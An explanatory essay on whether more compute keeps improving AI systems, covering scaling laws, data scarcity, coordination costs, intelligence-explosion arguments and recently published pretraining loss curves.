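# Does adding compute stop improving intelligence? Diminishing returns to scale and the cost of coordination

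## What it means for compute to stop helping

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. AI systems have grown more capable as companies spent exponentially growing amounts on compute, and each gain has usually cost more than the one before. Some people expect the gains from adding compute to keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. Others argue that they must shrink to zero, or even turn into losses, because a larger system, like a larger company, has more parts to connect and coordinate.

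### Four ways to spend more compute

"Adding compute" can mean four different things:

- Training a larger model. The developer gives the model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), usually feeds it more text, and gets a system that is more able before anyone asks it a question.
- Letting a finished model think longer. The model writes out more intermediate reasoning, or makes several attempts, before it gives an answer.
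- Running more copies at once, on separate jobs or on one shared job.
- Running the same system faster. The answers are the same and arrive sooner.

The four ways of adding compute require different amounts of coordination. A large training run uses many chips that have to exchange results, and copies working on the same task have to share what they have done. Copies answering unrelated customers don't need to coordinate. A faster chip or a longer chain of reasoning adds no new parts to coordinate, although each step in the chain has to wait for the one before it.

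Extra speed may also be useful without making a system more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, assumes that a system which merely runs faster has not become more intelligent, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode*, likewise treats an explosion of speed separately from an explosion of intelligence. Still, a researcher who does a year's thinking in a day would be worth having, even if the thoughts were ordinary. Chalmers similarly says that a modest rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would produce at least some of the effects of a large rise in intelligence.

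### Four kinds of returns

The table below uses invented numbers to show how output might respond as compute rises a thousandfold.

| Units of compute | Proportional returns | Diminishing returns | Saturating returns | Negative returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 40 | 19.9 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 80 | 19.99 | 5 |

With proportional returns, ten times the compute gives ten times the output. With diminishing returns, each added unit of compute still helps, but by less than the one before. In the table, each extra unit adds an average of about 1.1 to output between 1 and 10 units, but only about 0.04 between 100 and 1,000. Output still doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, without limit. With saturating returns, output has a ceiling, which is 20 in the table. With negative returns, output peaks and then falls as compute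 increases.

At 10 units, the values in the diminishing, saturating and negative columns are 20, 19 and 20. Someone who had seen only the first two rows could not tell which of the three patterns would follow. Anyone who infers a limit from a slowdown is in roughly the same position.

Whether the total of shrinking gains has a ceiling depends on how quickly they shrink. If each gain is half the last (10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on), the total never exceeds 20. If the gains are ten divided by one, two, three, four and so on (10, 5, 3.33, 2.5), the total eventually passes any number, even though the first two gains are the same as before.

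The fitted laws for training describe returns that diminish from the first unit of compute onward, so a smaller gain per unit is expected. In everyday debate, "diminishing returns" often just means disappointment. An undated blog note, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, suggests that the phrase should instead mean results worse than the fitted laws predict.

### The yardstick problem

The table gave "output" as a number without a unit. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and the choice of unit can change whether compute appears to stop helping. Chalmers noticed this problem in the argument that machines designing better machines would lead to runaway growth in intelligence. If the argument succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

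The basic measure for language models is pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) before any later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should adopt pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. Loss has a floor because text is partly random, so no model can predict it perfectly. Only the part above the floor, called the reducible loss, can shrink.

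*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert loss to a test score. If the reducible loss per token is L, the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L). An answer that needs T correct tokens in a row succeeds with probability e^(−LT), provided that errors are independent and any error makes the answer wrong. Four invented models can illustrate the effect. Each has half the reducible loss of the one before it and an irreducible loss of 1, and each test question needs 200 correct tokens.

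| Model | Prediction error | Test score | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.016 | 4% | 43 tokens |
| B | 1.008 | 20% | 87 tokens |
| C | 1.004 | 45% | 173 tokens |
| D | 1.002 | 67% | 347 tokens |

For the same four models, prediction error looks flat, the test score climbs fairly steadily, and task length doubles each time. If the table continued, the test score would flatten too because it can't exceed 100%, while task length has no such limit.

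The last column uses a formula that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives for any task made of repeated steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s is H = ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%, although the two models would score nearly the same on a test of single steps.

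The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct mistakes, but neither assumption holds for real models. Sinha and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when they could see their own earlier ones. These results support the general point but not the exact curve the formula predicts.

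In the "accelerating" column, task length doubles from one model to the next, but each model also needs far more compute than the last. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the training compute under a standard scaling law. Going from A to D would therefore take 90 × 90 × 90, or about 729,000 times the compute, for a task eight times as long. That is a steeply diminishing return per unit of compute. Task length accelerates over time only because compute has been growing exponentially. Progress can therefore accelerate while returns to compute diminish for the same models, and people who treat these as competing claims are often talking past each other.

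Real measurements also conflict. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) relays Anthropic figures in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index.

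Loss can also start falling faster without a matching change in measured capability. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found in OpenAI's figures that the logarithmic loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Two broad capability indices showed no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The evaluation group METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use extra output tokens. Loss alone would suggest near-stagnation until 2025 and a burst in 2026, but the indices don't support either conclusion.

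The right measure depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap smartphone can now defeat world champions. More compute is worthless to someone who only wants to beat humans, but it may be very valuable to someone whose engine has to beat other engines.

### How links multiply

The worry about coordination is that the number of links between parts grows faster than the number of parts. If each of n parts communicates with all the others, each has n−1 links. Every link is shared by two parts, so the total is n(n−1)/2. Ten parts have 45 links and a hundred parts have 4,950, which is 110 times as many. The same count underlies Brooks's law, the software engineering rule that adding people to a late project makes it later.

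A hierarchy needs far fewer links. If every part except the top one reports to exactly one superior, there are n−1 links: 9 for ten parts, 99 for a hundred. But messages take longer paths, and more of them go through the top. With 127 parts and two subordinates for each superior, the hierarchy needs 126 links where full connection would need 8,001, but a message between two parts at the bottom can take up to 12 steps instead of one. If every pair still exchanges the same number of messages, just over half of all messages start at, end at or pass through the top part. A hierarchy therefore reduces the number of links but not, by itself, the number of messages. To reduce messages too, the parts in the middle have to summarise what they pass on, or the work has to be divided into pieces that rarely affect one another.

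### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the case against ever-larger systems looks like this:

1. Returns to compute diminish.
2. A larger system has to consist of many parts that communicate.
3. The cost of communication grows faster than the number of parts.
4. Past some size, an added part costs more than it gives.
5. So hardware alone will not produce much greater intelligence.

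Each step is a separate claim and needs its own evidence, but people who accept the first step tend to accept the rest without it.

Suppose, in a toy model, that each part of a system does 100 units of work and each link between two parts takes 1 unit to maintain. Ten fully connected parts do 1,000 units of work, use 45 on links and have 955 left. A hundred parts have 5,050 left. The 101st part does 100 units of work but needs 100 new links, so it adds nothing. Each part after that reduces the total, and at 201 parts maintaining links takes up all the work. Coordination alone can therefore make returns negative, even if no part becomes less productive in its own work.

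Returns can also diminish forever without reaching a peak, as in the second column of the first table. Computer chips are a historical example. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Hardware capacity still doubled about every two years because the industry put more money and people into research. Thorstad reasonably uses the figure to argue that AI progress will also get harder, but it isn't evidence that more research ever made chips worse.

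We also can't locate the peak just from knowing that coordination overhead grows faster than the number of parts. If each link in the toy model subtracts a thousandth of a unit instead of a whole one, the peak moves from about 100 parts to about 100,000. If each link still subtracts a whole unit but the parts form a hierarchy, and the longer paths and busier centre do no harm, each new part adds a net 99 units and there is no peak. The formula n(n−1)/2 gives only the number of possible links, so we have to measure how many of them a job requires and how much each one subtracts.

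Proving that a peak exists would not be enough to establish the conclusion, because the peak might lie well beyond human ability. Hardware alone would then have produced much greater intelligence before it stopped helping. An owner can also leave surplus compute unused. Fogelson and colleagues observe that if extra compute makes a model worse, its developer can discard that model and keep the earlier, better one. Similarly, an owner can shrink a team that has grown too large. In practice, negative returns therefore limit one way of using compute, and the owner can put the spare hardware to work on a separate job.

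### Where the argument comes from

The pieces come from a long dispute over machines that improve themselves. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it fairly probable that, once engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. That is a very optimistic guess about returns to hardware, and the paper gives no calculation for it. Good argued that because the brain does so much at once, its successor would probably have to work in parallel too, and would be "largely a complicated communication system". He treated this as an engineering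 problem and suggested fitting the artificial neurons with tiny short-range radios.

Forty-five years later, Chalmers identified the weak point in Good's reasoning as the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A 10% improvement might lead to only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then level off at about 21%, which is saturation in the terms used here. Chalmers called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to an intelligence explosion but doubted that they would prevent one, since small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. Good's guess concerned the returns to money and hardware, whereas Chalmers was asking about the returns to intelligence,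 so the answer to one question does not settle the other.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves raised a different difficulty in a 2011 article replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake humans by 2045. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software depends on scientific understanding that comes slowly. Allen's "complexity brake" is the tendency of each advance in understanding to reveal a more complicated level beneath. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with flight, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the parts work together in the air. AI Impacts objects that a qualitative argument cannot show that progress will miss a particular date. The brake is also a claim about the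 difficulty of research, so it would apply even to a scientist working alone, who has no coordination costs.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals change history. But Barak argued that scientific progress has been accelerating, because science keeps supplying tools for more science. He also argued that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough.

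## What scaling laws say about returns to training compute

The best evidence that returns to compute diminish comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and compute. To make one, researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measure each model's loss on text it has not seen. They fit a curve to the results and extend it to models nobody has built. Developers can rarely afford to train a very large model twice, so they use the forecast to choose its size and how much text to train it on.

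The curves are usually power laws, which appear as straight lines on a graph with two logarithmic axes, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. In a power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. If ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, cutting the remaining loss by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again.

### Kaplan's law

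Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) established these trends for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

With the best model size for each compute budget, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Doubling the compute therefore cuts the loss by 3.4%, since 2^(−0.05) is about 0.966. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, because 20 × 0.05 = 1, and that requires 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

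The arrangement of the parameters hardly affected the loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. The team saw no sign of the curve flattening at its upper end, although they noted that it would have to do so before the loss reached zero.

### Chinchilla's law

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with an explicit floor:

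L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, or irreducible loss.
- A/N^a is the loss that comes from having too small a model.
- B/D^b is the loss that comes from having too little training text.
- A, B, a and b are fitted constants. A and B set the size of the two reducible terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink.

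The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. For each token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and the correction afterwards takes about twice as many operations as the prediction.

The paper then introduces Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Halving the 0.08 takes a model 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as large, and halving the 0.16 takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as much text. Compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text, so halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute.

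### Why a million became ninety

Kaplan's law has no floor, so its millionfold increase in compute halves the whole loss, while the ninetyfold increase under Chinchilla's formula halves only the part above the floor. Under Chinchilla's formula, no amount of compute could halve the Chinchilla model's whole loss of 1.94, because half of that is well below the floor of 1.69. With 91 times the compute, the formula puts the model's loss at about 1.81, a fall of 6%. Kaplan's law would have predicted a fall of 20%. For a model that is already good, the newer law therefore predicts a smaller fall in total loss from the same increase in compute.

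The laws also differ on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the text only 1.8 times longer, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

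At a fixed compute budget, a larger model can be worse because each extra parameter reduces the amount of text it can be trained on, not because of coordination. As the model grows, loss first falls and then rises. The best model size increases with the budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's result partly on the training schedule, which was the same for every run and so made short runs look worse than they should have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found the simpler cause that Kaplan's team had measured model size without counting the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process. Leaving them out matters most for small models, where they make up a large share of the total. When Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's formula, left out the embedding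 parameters and looked only at small models, they got nearly the same advice as Kaplan's. In their own experiments with tiny models, changing the schedule made little difference. They attribute the gap between the two loss curves to the same causes, together with the missing floor.

Chinchilla's constants also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One reason was that the Chinchilla paper had rounded an exponent of 0.2849 to 0.28. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed.

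| | Published constants | Revised constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model exponent (a) | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent (b) | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Reducible loss of the Chinchilla model | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |

The correction almost halves the compute needed for a given improvement, and it shows how uncertain the loss floor is. The published constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The revised constants give about 20, which matches the ratio used in training.

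Developers often depart from that ratio on purpose. It minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model costs less to run, so training one for much longer can be worthwhile. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

### What the formula implies

The next table extends Chinchilla's law, with the published constants, by three halvings of the reducible loss.

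| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 91 | 540 billion | 17 trillion | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 8,300 | 4.1 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| 760,000 | 32 trillion | 2,400 trillion | 0.03 | 1.72 |

Loss falls in every row, and would keep falling by smaller amounts in further rows. Both reducible terms shrink as N and D grow, and neither can drop below zero. So if the text grows along with the model, the formula allows returns, measured in loss, to saturate but never to turn negative. No term in the formula grows with the number of parts. If the penalty for connecting more parameters rose in larger networks, the measured losses should have started to bend upwards as the models grew, but they did not across the sizes in these experiments.

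That evidence doesn't account for communication delays between chips. The C in a scaling law counts arithmetic operations, and a chip performs none while it waits for data from other chips. Delays would therefore make a given number of operations take longer and cost more, without changing the curve.

### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord finds enthusiasm for these laws strange and sees them as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), his essay on the subject, defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. By Kaplan's exponent, the compute required then rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely regard a problem as tractable if the resources it requires grow that fast, and the powers they normally meet are seldom above 3. This is hard to see on the famous graphs because both axes are logarithmic and cropped to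 fit the line. On the compute graph, a millionfold increase in compute only halves the loss. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord remarks that in any other field people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

The 20th power depends on how he measures accuracy. If accuracy is instead one divided by the reducible loss, the power is about 6.5 with Chinchilla's published constants and 5.6 with the revised ones. Both powers are still very high, so his complaint holds under this measure too.

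Ord explains the paradox by arguing that there was a lot of room to spend more. In 2020 a big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible reward was enormous. Progress per year could therefore be impressive even though progress per dollar was poor. He adds that revenue might rise much faster than accuracy, in which case the spending could pay for itself.

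Ord cites an estimate that training compute grew fourfold a year. At that rate, each 91-fold increase takes a little over three years, and even Kaplan's millionfold increase takes only ten.

Whether training compute can keep growing depends on how much of the growth has to come from larger budgets. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) calculates what happens when yearly resources stay constant and only efficiency, the number of useful operations per unit of energy, improves. If a developer starts with one year's worth of compute and keeps adding to it for ten years, the total grows 11-fold with no efficiency improvement, about 90-fold if efficiency doubles every two years, and nearly 1,500-fold if it doubles every year. Under Chinchilla's published exponents, 90-fold growth halves the reducible loss, and 1,500-fold growth removes about two thirds of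 it. Lu's own charts use a lower exponent, 0.063, under which 90-fold growth removes only a quarter of the reducible loss.

Developers can therefore compensate for a poor exponent, but only while they keep finding efficiency gains or more money. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) says the largest training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. It estimates that such a run already costs around $500 million in compute and that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, investors may stop paying well before any technical limit applies.

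### What would count as a slowdown

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. The economist Scott Sumner saw this as a sign of diminishing returns in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, and argued that a person who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not learn ten times as much from a hundred. The writer Gwern replied in the comments that AI researchers had always known about diminishing returns and used the measured curves to plan their models. The news would therefore matter, he argued, only if the new models had done worse than those curves predicted.

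The reports didn't settle that. Gwern listed several possibilities, each with different implications for the future. The training run might have failed, the model might have used only ten times the compute of its predecessor instead of a hundred, or it might have predicted text as well as expected without becoming more useful.

Under Chinchilla's scaling law, ten times the compute should cut the reducible loss by about 30%. For the Chinchilla model, that would lower the total loss from 1.94 to about 1.86. A user might not notice the improvement and could conclude that scaling had failed, even though the law had held. Something like this may have happened with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though, according to Bengio and colleagues, its technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws.

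Outsiders can rarely run the test Gwern describes, because it requires both the loss and the compute of each model. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 plot loss against time, so readers can't tell from the curves alone whether returns improved or spending rose.

### When the text runs out

All of this assumes that the amount of training text grows with the model. The second row of the table requires 17 trillion tokens and the third requires 200 trillion. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute quadruples each year.

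If the training text stays at 10 trillion tokens while the model keeps growing, the model term in Chinchilla's formula shrinks toward zero but the data term stays at about 0.09. The loss then can't fall below 1.78, however much compute the developer adds.

The obvious remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Chinchilla's formula cannot predict the effect of this, because it counts repeated text as new. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, adds that the formula cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Researchers have therefore had to measure the effect of repetition separately.

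In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text. Gains continue until about 16 passes and end by 40, according to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). Their formula replaces the number of tokens with an effective number:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes and R* is a fitted constant. The first extra pass counts almost in full and each later one counts for less, so the effective number of tokens also saturates, never exceeding U × (1 + R*).

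Later experiments found that returns to compute can be negative when data is limited. Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens of web text but as much compute as they could use. With ordinary settings, too many passes over the text raised the loss, and so did too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team had picked the best number of passes for each.

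But the team could undo the damage by increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. With up to 30 times the usual amount, loss fell with each increase in model size from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, along a curve that levels off at 3.43. The team then trained several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models together already had a loss below 3.43, and the curve for adding more levelled off at 3.34, or 3.27 after further tuning. In this experiment, adding models that exchanged nothing during training lowered loss further than enlarging a single model.

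*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for repeated data to Chinchilla's law. The study trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over the data. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes, and N/U is the size of the model relative to the amount of unique text. In the experiments, each extra pass did more harm than the one before.

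They also compared the new formula with Chinchilla's on a budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. Chinchilla's formula gives a model of 700 million parameters trained for 10 passes, while the new one gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The team trained both, and the larger model reached a loss of about 2.88, compared with 3.02 for the smaller one. Stronger weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%. So extra compute can make a model worse when text is scarce, but that result comes from one way of spending the compute, and in both studies the researchers found a better one. These were small models trained on very small collections of text, and nobody has published the same test at the size of a commercial system.

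Developers can also look for more text. Gwern pointed out that people had been declaring the supply exhausted since 2020, while Common Crawl, the standard collection of web pages, didn't include Twitter. Training sets held a few million books, and he estimated that Google Books had a few hundred million. Bengio and colleagues mention images and video, which contain far more tokens but less meaning per token, and text written by models. Model-written text works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In other fields, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. Better selection also helps. In small-scale tests, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that improvements in training data between 2019 and 2025 saved more compute than improvements in model design.

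### How far to trust the curves

Bengio and colleagues call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". The laws have held while model size grew by six orders of magnitude, but they could break down beyond the range tested.

Kaplan's law shows how this can go wrong. Its line looked straight over the models the team trained, and developers relied on it for about two years, building models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that Chinchilla's data are not perfectly straight either, since the smallest, middle and largest runs gave slightly different lines. They left the curvature for later work. The largest model in their fit had about 16 billion parameters, while the last row of the table above has 32 trillion, around 2,000 times as many.

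## Whether lower prediction error means more ability

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but people care about what the model can do. Until late 2026, outsiders could hardly check how loss related to ability in the leading models, because the companies that built them kept their losses secret.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI measured them all on the same material from its codebase. It had kept this material out of training so that no model could do well by memorising it.

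*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities.

Reversing the calculation gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to probabilities of 37% and 40%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%, was the first to produce what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

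Cotra and Denain date the break in these figures to February 2026 and fit a straight line to each side. The second line is about seven times as steep as the first, though other ways of fitting the trend give from four to ten times, according to Techkoll.

Loss fell less evenly than the first line suggests. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The one exception he names is GPT-4.5, a larger model. People who said in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were close to right on this measure, but they were wrong to treat the stall as a limit.

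### Why the curve bent

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI fixed a problem of its own. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model nicknamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI repaired its training process, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and then used chips it had not been able to use well before. The timing fits this account, since five or six months seem to separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that any other explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

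A rival explanation is that AI models have begun to speed up AI research. If the cause is instead a backlog of unused ideas and chips, the steep part of the curve should end when the backlog runs out, whereas help from AI could grow as the models improve. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

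Anthropic's own loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, helps somewhat in choosing between them. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. According to METR's reading, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. If AI assistance were the main cause, the two curves would probably bend by similar amounts. A sharp bend at OpenAI, which had been stuck, looks more like a repair. But Anthropic's curve did steepen somewhat, and it ends with a large drop. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes an unreleased model from November with a much lower loss than its predecessors. So AI assistance may still explain part of the change.

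The same dispute exists over capability scores. In a late 2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and that people credit coding agents. But OpenAI's scores had sped up by the same factor in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning gave both companies the same boost, with Anthropic getting it a year later.

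The bend might also come partly from the way OpenAI measured loss, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes OpenAI's admission that the held-out material is small. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could have distorted the measurements. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and its published figures may not correct for the change. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text exactly as well as before will have a loss per token about 5% higher, because the same total error is divided among fewer tokens. A GPT-4-level loss of 0.91 would become 0.96. The chart could therefore omit real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were.

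Another complaint is that OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, tested open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The results on the three correlated strongly. This weakens the complaint, although Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models.

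### A chart of time, not compute

The horizontal axis of both companies' charts is the date, so none of this measures how much a unit of compute improves a model. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.06. A developer takes three years to make the first tenfold increase and five months to make the second. Loss falls by 0.02 a year in the first period and by 0.144 a year in the second, so the line on the chart becomes about seven times as steep even though the return to compute hasn't changed.

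A developer could get the same chart by finding better training methods in the second period, without buying more compute. For this reason, Raschka says he would still like to see the plot with training operations on the horizontal axis. Compute may well have grown less than outsiders assume. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer.

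OpenAI's figures therefore refute the claim that pretraining has stopped improving. They don't show that returns to compute have risen, since OpenAI could have got the same figures with falling returns if its spending had grown fast enough.

### Lower loss with a lower score

Four OpenAI models also illustrate Kaplan's point that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's capability index, using figures relayed by oaoage.

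| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, and Lorica attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3, but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering. The three Claude Sonnet models mentioned earlier fit the same pattern.

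Lower loss still seems to bring more ability when later training is similar. Of the two models in the table without long reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher, though two models are weak evidence. GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because they were comparing it with models that had improved in another way.

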